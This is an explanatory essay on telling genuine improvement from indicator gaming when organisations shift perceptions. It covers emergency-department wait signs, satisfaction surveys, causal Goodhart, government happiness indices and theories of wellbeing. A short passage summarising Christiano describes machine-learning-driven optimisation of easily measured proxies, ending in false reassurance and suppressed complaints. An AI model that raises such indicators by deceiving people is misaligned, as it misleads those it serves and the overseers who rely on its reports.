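# When shifting perceptions counts as genuine improvement rather than indicator gaming

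## What is the difference between improving a condition and improving how it is reported?

Hospitals, companies and governments mostly measure satisfaction, trust and wellbeing by asking people about them. The answers depend on what people think and feel, which is also part of what these organisations hope to improve. An organisation can therefore raise a score by changing the thing people are judging or by changing how they see it. Changing how people see a service can do them real good, but it can also raise the score without changing anything they care about, and no one can tell from the score alone which has happened.

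Patients in an emergency department might wait as long as they did last year but complain less, because a sign on the wall now tells them roughly how long the wait will be. Something close to this happened at two English hospitals, Southampton General and St George's in London, in a programme to make accident and emergency (A&E) departments calmer. Designers supplied signs, leaflets and digital platforms that covered the department, the waiting times and the treatment process (Ayling and Makin, *Designing a better A&E*, 2015). The Design Council's *Impact evaluation findings summary* reports that 75% of patients agreed that the signs made the wait less frustrating, the share who felt that staff had forgotten them fell from 17% to 9%, and complaints about information and communication fell "dramatically". Complaints about waiting times fell too, according to a case study of the programme,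 *Reducing Violence and Aggression in A&E* (2015).

The summary gives no waiting times from before or after, though, so the pilots don't show that patients waited just as long. The hospitals also ran a support programme for frontline staff over the same period, which may explain some of the calm.

*The effect of waiting on aggressive tendencies toward emergency department staff* (Efrat-Treister, Moriah and Rafaeli, 2020) reports a field experiment in a large Israeli hospital. The researchers surveyed 328 people in the waiting area over four weeks. In the second and third weeks, signs and pamphlets described the stages of a visit and how long each typically took, such as two hours for blood test results. In the first and fourth weeks, people got no such information. The researchers recorded how long each person had already waited and asked how much they would like to yell, curse or bang on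 a table. People with the information felt less aggressive than people without it during shorter waits, but more aggressive during longer ones. The researchers placed the turning point where the wait exceeded what the signs had led people to expect. They found the same pattern in a second survey a year later. Because the information varied by week rather than by person, some other difference between the weeks could have contributed. Still, the signs seem to have changed how a wait of a given length felt, making shorter waits better and longer waits worse.

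Six terms keep the parts of the case apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What an actor is supposed to improve | Prompt care, and perhaps a bearable wait |
| Indicator | The measured quantity that stands in for the target | Complaints per month, or an average satisfaction score |
| Circumstances | The facts outside a person's assessment of them | Three hours between arrival and seeing a doctor |
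| Standard of comparison | The expectation or benchmark against which a person judges their circumstances | "About two hours", from the sign |
| Felt state | What the person actually feels or judges, whether or not they report it | Anger, worry, or the view that three hours is fair enough |
| Report | The answer, score or rating the person gives | A complaint, or a 6 out of 10 |

The sign doesn't change the length of the wait and works largely by changing what people compare it with. *How CAHPS Surveys Measure Patient Experience*, an interview from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality about its patient surveys, explains that two people can receive identical care and give different satisfaction ratings because they expected different things. The agency's surveys therefore ask whether and how often particular things happened, such as a clinician communicating clearly, so that the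 answers, though still reports, describe circumstances.

*Effects of actual waiting time, perceived waiting time, information delivery* (1996) shows how much the standard matters. Researchers telephoned 1,631 people two to four weeks after an emergency department visit. People who thought they had waited less than they expected were more satisfied with the visit, but their actual waiting time did not predict their satisfaction. The researchers concluded that managing perceptions and expectations might raise satisfaction more effectively than shortening waits.

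That may be right about the score. But a satisfaction score that doesn't change with the length of the wait is a poor way to find out whether waits are too long, and it doesn't show that two extra hours were no burden to patients. The finding also isn't universal. *Effect of Queue Management System on Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Department*, a randomised trial, found that a queue management system shortened both the actual and the perceived wait, and that satisfaction rose.

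Whether the wait-time sign improved anything depends on the hospital's target. If the target is only to shorten waits, the sign didn't help. If it includes making the wait less of an ordeal, the hospital has a subjective target, one that consists at least partly in how people think or feel, and a calmer patient is a real gain. Knowing the wait may also have practical benefits. Patients surveyed for *Availability of Emergency Department Wait Times Information* expected it to help them manage their other commitments.

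A benefit of this kind need not show up in the score. *Effect of waiting time estimates on patients satisfaction in the emergency department* (Alrajhi, Aljerian and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who received an estimate with patients who did not, 100 people in all. Satisfaction with the waiting time averaged 5.92 out of 10 with an estimate and 5.45 without, a difference that chance could easily explain, yet 70% of participants preferred to have an estimate. The trial was small and the scores varied widely, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, if those patients were right about what they preferred, the estimate had a value to them that the rating barely reflected.

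Indicator gaming, by contrast, means improving an indicator without a matching gain in the target, whether or not anyone intends it. A manager games the indicator in this sense if they put up the sign out of kindness and then sincerely present the drop in complaints as proof that waits have improved.

### Goodhart's law and its causal form

The general worry about indicators is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he claimed that a pattern observed in statistics is likely to "collapse" once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. This means the link between an indicator and its target tends to break when somebody starts using the indicator to guide policy.

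The link between an indicator and its target can break for different reasons. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed four, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later worked out more formally. Causal Goodhart matters most here. An indicator and a target may go together because the target causes the indicator, or because something else causes both. Raising the indicator by a route that bypasses the target then leaves the target unchanged. The other three types are regressional (selecting on an imperfect indicator also selects for its errors), extremal (extreme values of the indicator occur in conditions where the old link no longer holds) and adversarial (someone with different goals exploits the indicator).

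Garrabrant illustrates the causal type with a person who avoids doctors. Healthy people hear little bad news about their health, so an absence of bad news goes with being healthy. This person avoids bad news by never making an appointment, but is no healthier as a result. Garrabrant was unsure whether this explains why people really stay away from doctors, but the example still shows the difference between selecting and intervening. People selected from a crowd because they had no bad news from their doctors would be healthier than average, whereas skipping appointments is an intervention that changes only what a person hears.

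Complaints work the same way. Long waits cause complaints, so a department with few complaints probably has tolerable waits, and a patient choosing between hospitals could sensibly use the figure. A department that hides its complaint forms lowers the figure without helping anyone. The sign lowers complaints by lowering frustration, so it is a successful intervention if the target is patients' frustration, but a case of causal Goodhart if the target is the length of the wait. (Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart further, by where in the causal chain the actor intervenes.) The avoider's case is slightly ambiguous in the same way, because staying away from the doctor may also give some peace of mind.

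### Where the indicator may be part of the target

Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), gives a list that brings the ambiguity out. Christiano, also an alignment researcher, was describing a future in which machine learning makes people far better at reaching whatever goals they can measure easily and quickly. His example of such a goal is getting Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is a different sort of task, and trial and error won't do it, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano then pairs easily measured goals with the harder ones they stand in for. Three of his pairs matter here:

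- improving someone's reported life satisfaction, against helping them live a good life;
- reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty, against increasing their knowledge;
- reducing reported crimes, against preventing crime.

He lists these as examples of one problem, which they are for his purposes, but reported crime differs from the other two. A crime report is not part of the crime, and a burglary is still a burglary if the victim never reports it. If the police make reporting tiresome enough, the figures fall without making anyone better off. But feeling satisfied with one's life may well be part of living well, so someone who comes to feel more satisfied has perhaps gained part of the target itself, even if nothing else in their life has changed.

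In the life satisfaction pair, reported satisfaction can also differ from felt satisfaction, much as a crime figure can differ from the amount of crime. A person may give their life 9 out of 10 because the interviewer seems nice. So a rise in the score is a genuine improvement only if the person feels more satisfied and feeling more satisfied is worth something.

Uncertainty is an intermediate case. A person who feels sure and is wrong has not learned anything. But not knowing is often a burden in itself, as when someone is waiting for test results, and knowing something ordinarily involves some confidence in it. Reducing the feeling of uncertainty can relieve the burden without adding any knowledge. It can also do harm, because doubt prompts people to check.

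In later remarks on policing, Christiano imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. Suppressing a complaint is the simple case, because it changes only the indicator. A false sense of security is more complicated. It makes people feel better, and fear of crime makes life worse even for those who never become victims, but it also makes people less likely to take precautions such as locking their doors.

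### Satisfaction, trust and wellbeing

Being satisfied with something, whether a wait, a doctor or a whole life, means judging it against a standard. AHRQ's *What Is Patient Experience?* defines patient satisfaction by whether care met the patient's expectations, so on that definition lowering expectations is a genuine way to raise satisfaction. This seems suspect because hospitals rarely want satisfaction for its own sake. They use it as an indicator of good care, which doesn't improve when patients expect less of it.

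Trust can be warranted or unwarranted. In the English pilots, 78% of patients agreed that the signs made them feel they could trust the staff to know what they were doing. A well-designed sign is weak evidence of clinical skill, but it is some evidence that the department is well organised. 82% of patients also agreed that the signs displayed the steps they actually went through, so their trust was at least partly warranted. More trust would be a bad outcome in a department that did not deserve it. The sensible target is warranted trust, which can't be measured just by asking patients how much they trust the staff.

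Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and people disagree about what it consists of. If it consists only of how life feels, a change in perception can by itself be an improvement. If it also includes things like health, knowledge or real relationships, the same change might be a small part of an improvement, or it might hide a loss.

### Reframing, expectation management and reassurance

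Three ways of changing perceptions come up repeatedly in medicine, services and conversations with AI systems, and each can be used honestly or deceptively.

Reframing changes how a person interprets or compares circumstances that stay the same. For example, a patient who sees later arrivals go in first may think the staff are disorganised or playing favourites. A nurse who explains that doctors see the sickest people first changes how the patient interprets the wait. The explanation is usually true, but it would be deceptive if the patient was waiting because the staff had lost the patient's notes.

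Expectation management changes what a person expects, so that they judge the same experience differently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *How to adjust the expected waiting time to improve patient's satisfaction?*, present adjusting the expected wait as an alternative to shortening the actual one. *Patients' time perception in the waiting room of an ambulatory emergency unit* recommends that caregivers overestimate the waiting time, because patients who expect a longer wait than they get are more satisfied. A cautious estimate is fair if the patient is told it is cautious. But a nurse who believes the wait will be one hour and says two is raising satisfaction with a false statement, and the patient may act on it by cancelling an appointment or going home untreated.

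Reassurance is telling or showing a person, truly or falsely, that things are better or safer than they feared. *Waiting management at the emergency department*, a study of how staff handle waits that patients find unacceptable, describes both kinds. Staff try to change the experience of waiting by "calming and informing" or by "feinting to cover up". Calming and informing includes listening, showing concern and explaining how the department works, and staff report that patients become less worried, irritated and afraid. A convincing feint could presumably produce the same calm, and a patient who never saw through it would have no reason to give a different rating.

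## Can a measure be gamed when it is partly what it measures?

A patient's rating is the last step in a chain of causes. Circumstances affect what the patient believes. After half an hour in a waiting room, a patient will usually think they have waited about that long, although a dull room may make it seem longer. That belief and the patient's standard of comparison together produce the felt state. Half an hour is annoying to someone who expected twenty minutes and a relief to someone who expected an hour. The felt state and the patient's habits in using the scale then produce the rating. Some people never give anything a 10, and others think it rude to go below a 7.

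A hospital can raise the rating by acting on any part of this chain, but its action affects only the later parts. Shorter waits can change everything from the patient's beliefs to the rating. Posting a longer estimated wait changes the patient's standard of comparison, and therefore how the patient feels and the rating, but not the wait itself. A nurse who asks patients for a good rating may change only the rating.

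### Three forms of causal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three forms, according to what the actor changes.

In a shared cause intervention, the actor changes something that affects both the target and the indicator. The paper's example is a pair of tests on which students tend to get similar scores, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking skills, this shared cause changes, and scores on the two tests will probably be less closely correlated than before.

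Suppose a hospital's target is patients' recovery, its indicator is their satisfaction, and long waits harm both. Cutting every wait to 20 minutes improves both. But waits no longer differ between patients, so a patient's satisfaction becomes a poorer guide to how well they are recovering. This kind of intervention changes circumstances, at the start of the chain, and can do a lot of good. The hospital would be mistaken, though, to treat every later rise in satisfaction as a further gain in recovery.

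In an intermediary intervention, the actor changes something through which the target affects the indicator. If the target is a short wait, patients' beliefs and feelings both lie between the target and the rating. A hospital that took down the clocks so that patients lost track of time would be acting on an intermediary. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the actor fixes the intermediary at some value, after which the indicator carries no information about the target.

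Metric manipulation means setting the indicator directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. If the teacher changes only some of them, the grades are still somewhat useful. In a hospital, manipulation happens at the last step, when staff ask patients for a score of 9 or somebody edits the forms.

Expectations don't fit neatly into any of these forms, because they affect a patient's rating without being a step between the wait and the rating. Another of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, the cobra effect, fits better. It is named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the general version, someone with an incentive to raise an indicator finds a cause of it that the regulator had not observed, or that had never varied before, and changes that cause. Expected waits could easily be such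 a cause. As long as nobody tries to influence them, monthly changes in satisfaction may mostly reflect changes in the waits. If staff then earn a bonus for satisfaction, they have a reason to change the expected wait posted on the sign, since that is much cheaper than hiring another doctor.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, to illustrate how the diagnosis depends on the target. Suppose that patients' felt state, on a scale from 0 to 10, follows the formula

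Felt state = 6 + 0.1 × (expected wait − perceived wait)

with both waits in minutes. Suppose also that patients perceive their waits accurately, and that they report what they feel unless somebody presses them to do otherwise. At the start, the wait is 30 minutes and people expect 20, so the felt state is 6 + 0.1 × (20 − 30) = 5. The hospital has four options:

- A: cut the wait to 20 minutes.
- B: truthfully announce that the wait is 30 minutes.
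- C: falsely announce that the wait is 40 minutes.
- D: have staff press patients for high marks.

| | Wait | Expected wait | Felt state | Report | Improvement if the target is the wait? | If it is the felt state? | If it is a felt state resting on true beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| A | 20 | 20 | 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
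| C | 30 | 40 | 7 | 7 | No | Yes | No |
| D | 30 | 20 | 5 | 6 | No | No | No |

The shorter wait, the honest sign and the pressure from staff all produce a report of 6, so nobody could tell them apart by score alone. The false announcement gets the highest score, so a manager who tried each option for a month and kept the best-rated one would end up lying to patients.

The false announcement misleads patients about the standard they judge their wait against. By the time they fill in the survey, they know they waited 30 minutes, but they still think 40 minutes was an honest estimate. So if the hospital wants patients' satisfaction to rest on true beliefs, it has to check where their expectations came from as well as whether they know how long they waited.

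If the hospital's sign announced every wait accurately, the expected and perceived waits would always be equal, and the formula would give 6 whether patients waited thirty minutes or five hours. Patients would no longer be annoyed by waiting longer than they expected, and nobody would have lied, but the hospital could no longer use the score to tell whether waits were getting worse.

Real patients would object to a five-hour wait, but the formula leaves out any dislike of waiting for its own sake. Subtracting 0.02 points for every minute of waiting would put the shorter wait (5.6) ahead of the honest sign (5.4), though the false announcement would still come first (6.4).

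Diagnosing causal Goodhart therefore requires specifying the target first. The honest sign has the same effects whatever the hospital's target, but it is an example of causal Goodhart only if that target is shorter waits.

### When the felt state is part of the target

Manheim and Garrabrant's three forms treat the target, the intermediary and the indicator as separate things that are causally linked. That works well enough for the length of a wait and a rating, but not for a felt state and a target that includes it. If the hospital's target includes patients being calm, a patient's calm is part of meeting the target rather than a cause of meeting it. Philosophers call this relation constitution, as opposed to causation.

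The distinction matters because the usual way to study a causal link is to change one thing and see whether the other follows. The philosopher James Woodward gave an influential definition of such a change in 2003, which Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, set out in detail. An intervention on X, made to find out its effect on Y, has to meet four conditions:

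1. It causes X to change.
2. It overrides the other causes of X.
3. It affects Y only by way of X.
4. It is statistically independent of anything else that affects Y by another route.

For example, a hospital might hire more doctors to see whether shorter waits make patients more satisfied. If the extra doctors also allow longer consultations, the experiment fails the third condition, because the longer consultations may themselves raise satisfaction.

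A whole and its parts can't meet the third condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing, so nobody can make a leaf fold this way without changing the cells. A touch changes the leaf's movement and the cells together, and doesn't change the cells by way of the movement. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it reaches its effect along more than one path, as a person with thick fingers might press two keys at once. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that every intervention on a whole is fat-handed, because a whole can't change unless at least one of its parts does. They note that Woodward's definition has the same problem with things related by definition or logic. Their argument should therefore also apply to a felt state that is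 part of the definition of wellbeing, even though the state isn't a physical part of anything.

Woodward changed his definition in response to difficulties of this kind. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he allows an intervention on a whole to work through its parts. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he argues that it is a mistake to require those parts to stay fixed. Philosophers still disagree about how best to define interventions in these cases, but they agree on the claim that matters here, that a whole can't change while all its parts stay the same.

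If the hospital's target is the patient's felt state itself, no intervention can change one without the other. The honest sign in the worked example is then not a case of causal Goodhart, because it changes the target.

If the felt state is only one part of the target, the conclusion is weaker. As Baumgartner and Gebharter point out, a part may change without the whole changing. Improving one part can also worsen another. Suppose the target is a patient's wellbeing, which includes peace of mind and health. A doctor who falsely tells a patient that a lump is harmless improves the patient's peace of mind, which is a real part of the target. If the patient then skips treatment, their wellbeing as a whole may fall. So someone can game a measure of one part of the target by improving that part in a way that harms the rest.

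Staff can also game a rating at the last step of the chain. The rating itself isn't part of the patient's wellbeing, even if the feeling behind it is, so pressing patients for high marks fails on all three targets in the table.

Baumgartner and Gebharter propose a kind of evidence that parts constitute a whole. If researchers keep finding new causes of the whole, and each one also changes some part, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe this approach as inferring constitution from the impossibility of breaking the coupling between whole and parts. It requires measuring the whole separately from its parts, as a botanist can by watching a leaf and measuring its cells. So it can't settle whether satisfaction is part of wellbeing or only goes along with it, because nobody can measure a person's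 wellbeing as a whole without first deciding whether satisfaction belongs in it.

### Does the question create the feeling?

The chain also assumes that there is a felt state for the report to express. That is plausible for a patient who is furious about a wait, but less obvious for someone rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. If people have no settled view until an interviewer asks, the survey partly creates what it is supposed to measure, and whoever controls the questions has some control over the view itself as well as the report of it.

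In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), Schwarz and Strack argue that people answer questions about their well-being by forming a judgement on the spot, rather than by looking up a stable inner state. On their account, people use whatever comes to mind and stop searching once they have enough to answer.

Some of their best-known evidence comes from changing the order of questions. In one experiment, students reported their life satisfaction and how often they went on dates. In another, people reported their satisfaction with their life and with their marriage. The table gives the correlation between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

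| Order of questions | Life satisfaction and dating frequency | Life satisfaction and marital satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| General question first | −.12 | .32 |
| Specific question first | .66 | .67 |
| Specific question first, after an introduction announcing both | .15 | .18 |

Asking about dates or marriage first seems to have brought the subject to mind and given it more weight in how people judged their lives. The introduction removed most of the effect. Schwarz and Strack think this is because people try not to repeat themselves in conversation, so those who had just described their marriage took the general question to be about the rest of their life. When the survey asked about work and leisure as well as marriage before the general question, the correlation for marriage was .46, presumably because people then had more to draw on. Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective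 Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, report correlations of .16, .55 and .26 from the same dating experiment for how happy students were with their dating, rather than how often they dated. These follow the same pattern but vary less.

Another experiment fits the chain particularly well, because memories affected the answers in opposite ways. Participants recalled three good or three bad events and then rated their lives from 1 to 11. Those who recalled good recent events gave higher ratings than those who recalled bad ones (8.9 against 7.1). When the events were at least five years old, the order reversed, with 7.5 for good events and 8.5 for bad ones. Schwarz and Strack argue that people counted recent events as part of their present life but used distant ones as a standard of comparison, so an old misfortune made the present look better.

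They also point out that people's answers aren't very stable. The correlation between two answers to the same life-satisfaction question is usually about .40, and it does not exceed .60 even when the interviewer asks twice in one hour.

Later research has cast doubt on the stronger versions of this view. Richard Lucas reviews that research in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (2018), starting with the claim that people judge their lives by their current mood. In the classic experiments, researchers had people write about happy or unhappy events, or contacted them on days with good or bad weather, and then asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People in the pleasant conditions said they were much more satisfied.

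Lucas doubts these results partly because the studies averaged only 11 participants per group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The reported effects were also larger than they should have been. If writing about a happy event raises life satisfaction by improving mood, it should affect satisfaction less than it affects mood, because only part of the change in mood would carry over. But the effects on satisfaction were typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, as large as the usual effects on mood or larger. Lucas also objects that researchers analysed very similar experiments in different ways and emphasised different results, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect.

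Yap and colleagues ran nine replications of the mood experiments, with samples five to ten times as large, and found an average effect of around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no systematic influence of weather on life satisfaction among almost a million US residents. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) failed to reproduce the large effects of question order, and their meta-analysis found that most studies of question order had reported only small differences.

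The most direct test is *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* (Lucas, Freedman and Cornman, 2018). The researchers asked people about their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of an interview lasting about an hour, and also had their answers from earlier years. The two interview answers had a correlation of only .62, close to the instability that Schwarz and Strack had complained about. But the second answer matched the earlier years' answers as well as the first did, with correlations of about .40 to .50 for both. It should have matched them less well if the questions in between had distorted it. The researchers concluded that material made salient during the interview had "only small effects" on the final judgement. Much of the instability therefore looks like random error, which largely averages out across a big survey and which nobody can use to raise the score.

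Lucas co-wrote both the weather study and the interview study, so he is hardly neutral. But Schwarz and Strack also reviewed a lot of their own work, and the later studies used far larger samples.

Context still matters sometimes. Deaton (2012) found that people in a large Gallup survey reported moderately lower life satisfaction if the interviewer had just asked them about politics. Adding one question that turned people's attention back to their own lives removed the effect. So a survey's designer has some influence over the score. People may really have felt a little worse about their lives for a minute, but a change that a single question can undo has very little to do with how well they are living.

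These findings are also about life satisfaction, on which people have had years to form a view. Robinson and Klein compare it to liking coffee. A novice may have to work out how much they like it, while an experienced drinker can answer from memory. Robinson and Klein suggest that many people can also answer from memory when asked how happy they are. A patient rating a single hospital visit may be more like the novice. If so, the wording and timing of the question could affect the ratings that services collect more than they affect ratings of life satisfaction.

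### When a government wants a happier score

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, consider the case where a government has the target. Britain, France, Germany and China had all declared an interest in pursuing national happiness. Frey and Gallus argue that once a national happiness index becomes an official goal, people can no longer trust it, even if it used to measure happiness well.

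One reason is that citizens may answer strategically. A left-wing person under a right-wing government can express disapproval by claiming to be less happy than they are, and a supporter can claim to be happier. They lose almost nothing by doing this, and no one can check. Frey and Gallus don't predict which way the index would move, since that depends on how many people exaggerate in each direction and by how much. Strategic answering affects only the last step of the chain, because people change their reports but feel the same as before.

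The other reason is that the government can manipulate the index. Frey and Gallus list several methods, which act at very different points.

| What the government does | What this changes | Could it make anyone happier? |
|---|---|---|
| Influences how people see the economy, through the media | Beliefs, and perhaps the felt state | Yes |
| Rearranges the survey questions | The report, and perhaps briefly the felt state | Hardly |
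| Leaves out unhappy groups such as prisoners, or adds happy ones such as tourists | Whose reports count | No |
| Follows up non-respondents who are probably happy and ignores the others | Whose reports count | No |
| Discards inconvenient answers as insincere outliers | Which reports count | No |
| Alters or drops responses | The recorded reports | No |
| Switches to a more favourable index | The choice of indicator | No |

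Most of these methods alter the survey. Leaving prisoners out of the sample raises the average without changing what anyone feels or says, so it is gaming under any sensible definition of the target.

Influencing how people see the economy is different because it may make them happier. Frey and Gallus observe that most citizens have little direct experience of economic conditions and rely on what the media report. Someone who hears that the economy is recovering may worry less about losing their job, and worrying less is a way of being happier. Yet Frey and Gallus put this first in a list of ways to raise the index without improving people's actual conditions or wellbeing. They don't distinguish a campaign that changes how people feel from a trick that changes only the figures. Making that distinction requires an account of what happiness is, a question they set aside.

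The worked example suggests how to separate two cases. If unemployment has fallen and people haven't noticed, a government that publicises the true figure is doing what the honest sign did. Claiming that unemployment has fallen when it has risen is like making the false announcement. People may feel better either way, but if the government misleads them, they may also take on a mortgage they can't afford or vote for a government that has let them down.

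Frey and Gallus support their warning with examples of governments manipulating other statistics, such as public debt in Greece and Italy and inflation in Argentina, but give no case of a manipulated happiness index. They advise using many indicators, because a government will find it harder to distort all of them and observers will find it easier to spot a distortion. This would help against tampering with the sample, but it would be less useful for judging a change in perceptions. If reported happiness rose while unemployment and incomes stayed the same, observers could see that something else had moved the index, but they still wouldn't know whether people felt better or had only given higher marks.

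Frey and Gallus also have an objection that doesn't depend on measurement. They think citizens should reject the idea of a government that maximises their happiness, because it treats the government as a benevolent dictator and undermines democratic debate. They think governments should instead establish the conditions in which people can pursue happiness as they see fit. That objection would apply even if a campaign made people happier by changing how they saw the economy and the index recorded the gain accurately.

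## If someone comes to see an unchanged life more favourably, are they better off?

When the target is a person's overall wellbeing, whether a change of view counts as an improvement depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. One case, with a few variations, shows where the theories disagree.

Suppose Ruth lost the use of her legs in an accident three years ago and will not regain it. She lives with her sister, sees friends most weeks and translates novels at home. When her doctor asks her to rate her life, she says 5 out of 10, mainly because she compares it with her life before the accident. Over one winter she stops making that comparison. She comes to care more about her friends and work, and judges her life by those instead. She now says 8 and means it, and she is less sad from day to day. Her legs, income, friends and work have not changed over the winter.

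In this basic case, nobody has misled or pressured Ruth, and she hasn't given up anything she could have had. Three variants of the case change these conditions.

- **Falsehood.** Ruth's new view depends on her belief that people read and admire her translations. In fact the publisher throws them away, and her sister secretly pays the fees.
- **Oppression.** Since the accident Ruth's family have kept her at home and taught her that disabled people shouldn't expect to earn money, marry or make their own decisions. She has come to agree, and gives this confined life an 8.
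- **Abandoned goal.** Ruth wanted to go back to teaching, and her old school has offered her a post. She knows that she could do it, but she is afraid of failing, so she talks herself out of wanting it and feels content.

### Hedonism and life satisfaction

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of a positive balance of pleasure over pain, both broadly understood. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the case for this view, which is that agony is bad primarily because of how it feels, and that it is hard to see how something a person never experiences could make their life better or worse.

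Ruth is less sad in all four versions, so a hedonist would say she has gained something in each. Her sister's deception doesn't reduce the gain as long as Ruth never finds out. But the 8 doesn't matter in itself to a hedonist. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, points out that for a hedonist, feeling satisfied with one's life is only one pleasant feeling among many. If Ruth gave her life a higher mark but felt just as sad at breakfast, a hedonist would say she was no better off. Hedonists also have to count later feelings. Teaching might have given Ruth twenty enjoyable years, in which case talking herself out of it made her worse off overall.

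The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives anyone who plugs into it a pleasant simulated life. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be good for people, which many find hard to believe. In the falsehood variant, Ruth's sister does on a small scale what the machine does.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, discusses a similar case. A businessman dies believing that his family love him, his neighbours respect him and his firm is doing well. In fact his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his business partner was stealing from the firm. Petersen doubts that this refutes hedonism. Drawing on the philosopher Fred Feldman, he suggests that people struggle to imagine a deception that nobody ever discovers, because in real life the man would probably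 find out and be miserable. He also thinks that people would be less sure about the case if the man had preferred not to know. These points explain away some of the intuition, but perhaps not all of it, since a reader can suppose that Ruth's sister never reveals the secret and still not want Ruth's life.

Life satisfaction theorists hold that wellbeing consists of a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, by their own standards. The judgement matters because the person is the authority on what makes their life go well, a view Plant calls subjectivism. Life satisfaction theorists can't say that the judgement matters because it is pleasant, since they would then have to count every other pleasant feeling too, and would be hedonists.

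The theory is attractive because it seems odd to tell someone that a thing is good for them when they firmly believe it isn't. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* gives the example of a painter who is poor, rejected and miserable, but who judges that painting is a better life for them than accountancy. A hedonist has to say the painter would be better off as an accountant if accountancy would make them happier, whereas a life satisfaction theorist can say the painter is right. Ruth likewise judges her life to be better than it was, so on this theory it is better, in all four versions.

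### Sumner's two conditions

The philosopher Wayne Sumner agreed that a person's view of their own life has authority, but only if the view is really theirs. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that wellbeing is authentic happiness, meaning happiness that is informed and autonomous.

Under the information condition, as Petersen reconstructs it, happiness doesn't count as wellbeing if it rests on false beliefs about parts of life that clearly matter to the person. People know enough when no further information would change how they judge their lives. So Ruth's 8 doesn't count if she would go back to 5 on learning what happened to her translations, but it does if she would say that she loved the work and never much minded who read it.

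Sumner thought there was "no right answer" about how someone who finds out later should look back, and that it was up to them. Petersen objects that this leaves unclear which informed judgement has authority. Ruth might call those years worthless on the day she finds out and good a year later. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's account of his conditions leads him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

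Petersen also points out that the condition should apply to misery. In his example, a stranger points a toy gun at someone's head, counts to ten and walks away. The victim, who thinks the gun is real, has never felt worse. But the misery rests on a false belief, so on Petersen's reading of the theory the victim wasn't badly off during the count. That is hard to accept, and it matters for whether reassurance makes people better off. A patient who has spent a week in terror over a mistaken diagnosis surely gains something when the doctor corrects it.

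Under the autonomy condition, happiness doesn't count if it comes from oppression, such as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Petersen quotes Sumner's explanation that people in these situations "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". Ruth's family chose her standards for her, so her 8 isn't evidence that she is doing well.

Sumner didn't say exactly what autonomy is, which makes the abandoned goal harder to judge. Ruth knows the facts and nobody indoctrinated her, so if only other people's influence can undermine autonomy, her contentment counts. It may not count if fear can undermine autonomy too.

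### Desires and lists

Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Most versions require that they actually get it. This is the view's main attraction, since people who want friends don't usually want just the impression of having them. *The Elements of Well-Being* argues that people can tell from the inside whether they feel pleasure, but not whether their projects have succeeded. Someone may wrongly believe that they have good friends and have created things of lasting value. In the falsehood variant, Ruth wants readers but has none, so believing she has them doesn't give her what she wants.

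Ruth's desire to walk is now weaker, and her desires for some things she already has are stronger. If wellbeing is the sum of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, she is better off. But an example from Derek Parfit, which Plant retells, casts doubt on this way of counting. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake up every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and gives you a lifetime's supply. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. You now have an extra desire every day and you always fulfil it, yet your life doesn't seem any better.

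If reframing only gave Ruth desires she had already fulfilled, it would be like the drug. One way to distinguish the two cases is to count only what Parfit called global desires, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict, thinking about life as a whole, doesn't want to be an addict, whereas Ruth may well want to be someone who cares more about her friends and her work than about walking.

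Another version goes by what people would want if they knew all the facts and had time to think. On that version, the abandoned goal is probably a loss, because a well-informed Ruth would probably still want to teach. She would probably also want more than her family allows her. But if only her present desires count, both variants look like gains.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, lists happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations among these goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) illustrates the appeal of such theories with a contented couch potato. He may enjoy his life and have what he wants, but a list theorist can say that he is missing something because he does very little with his abilities.

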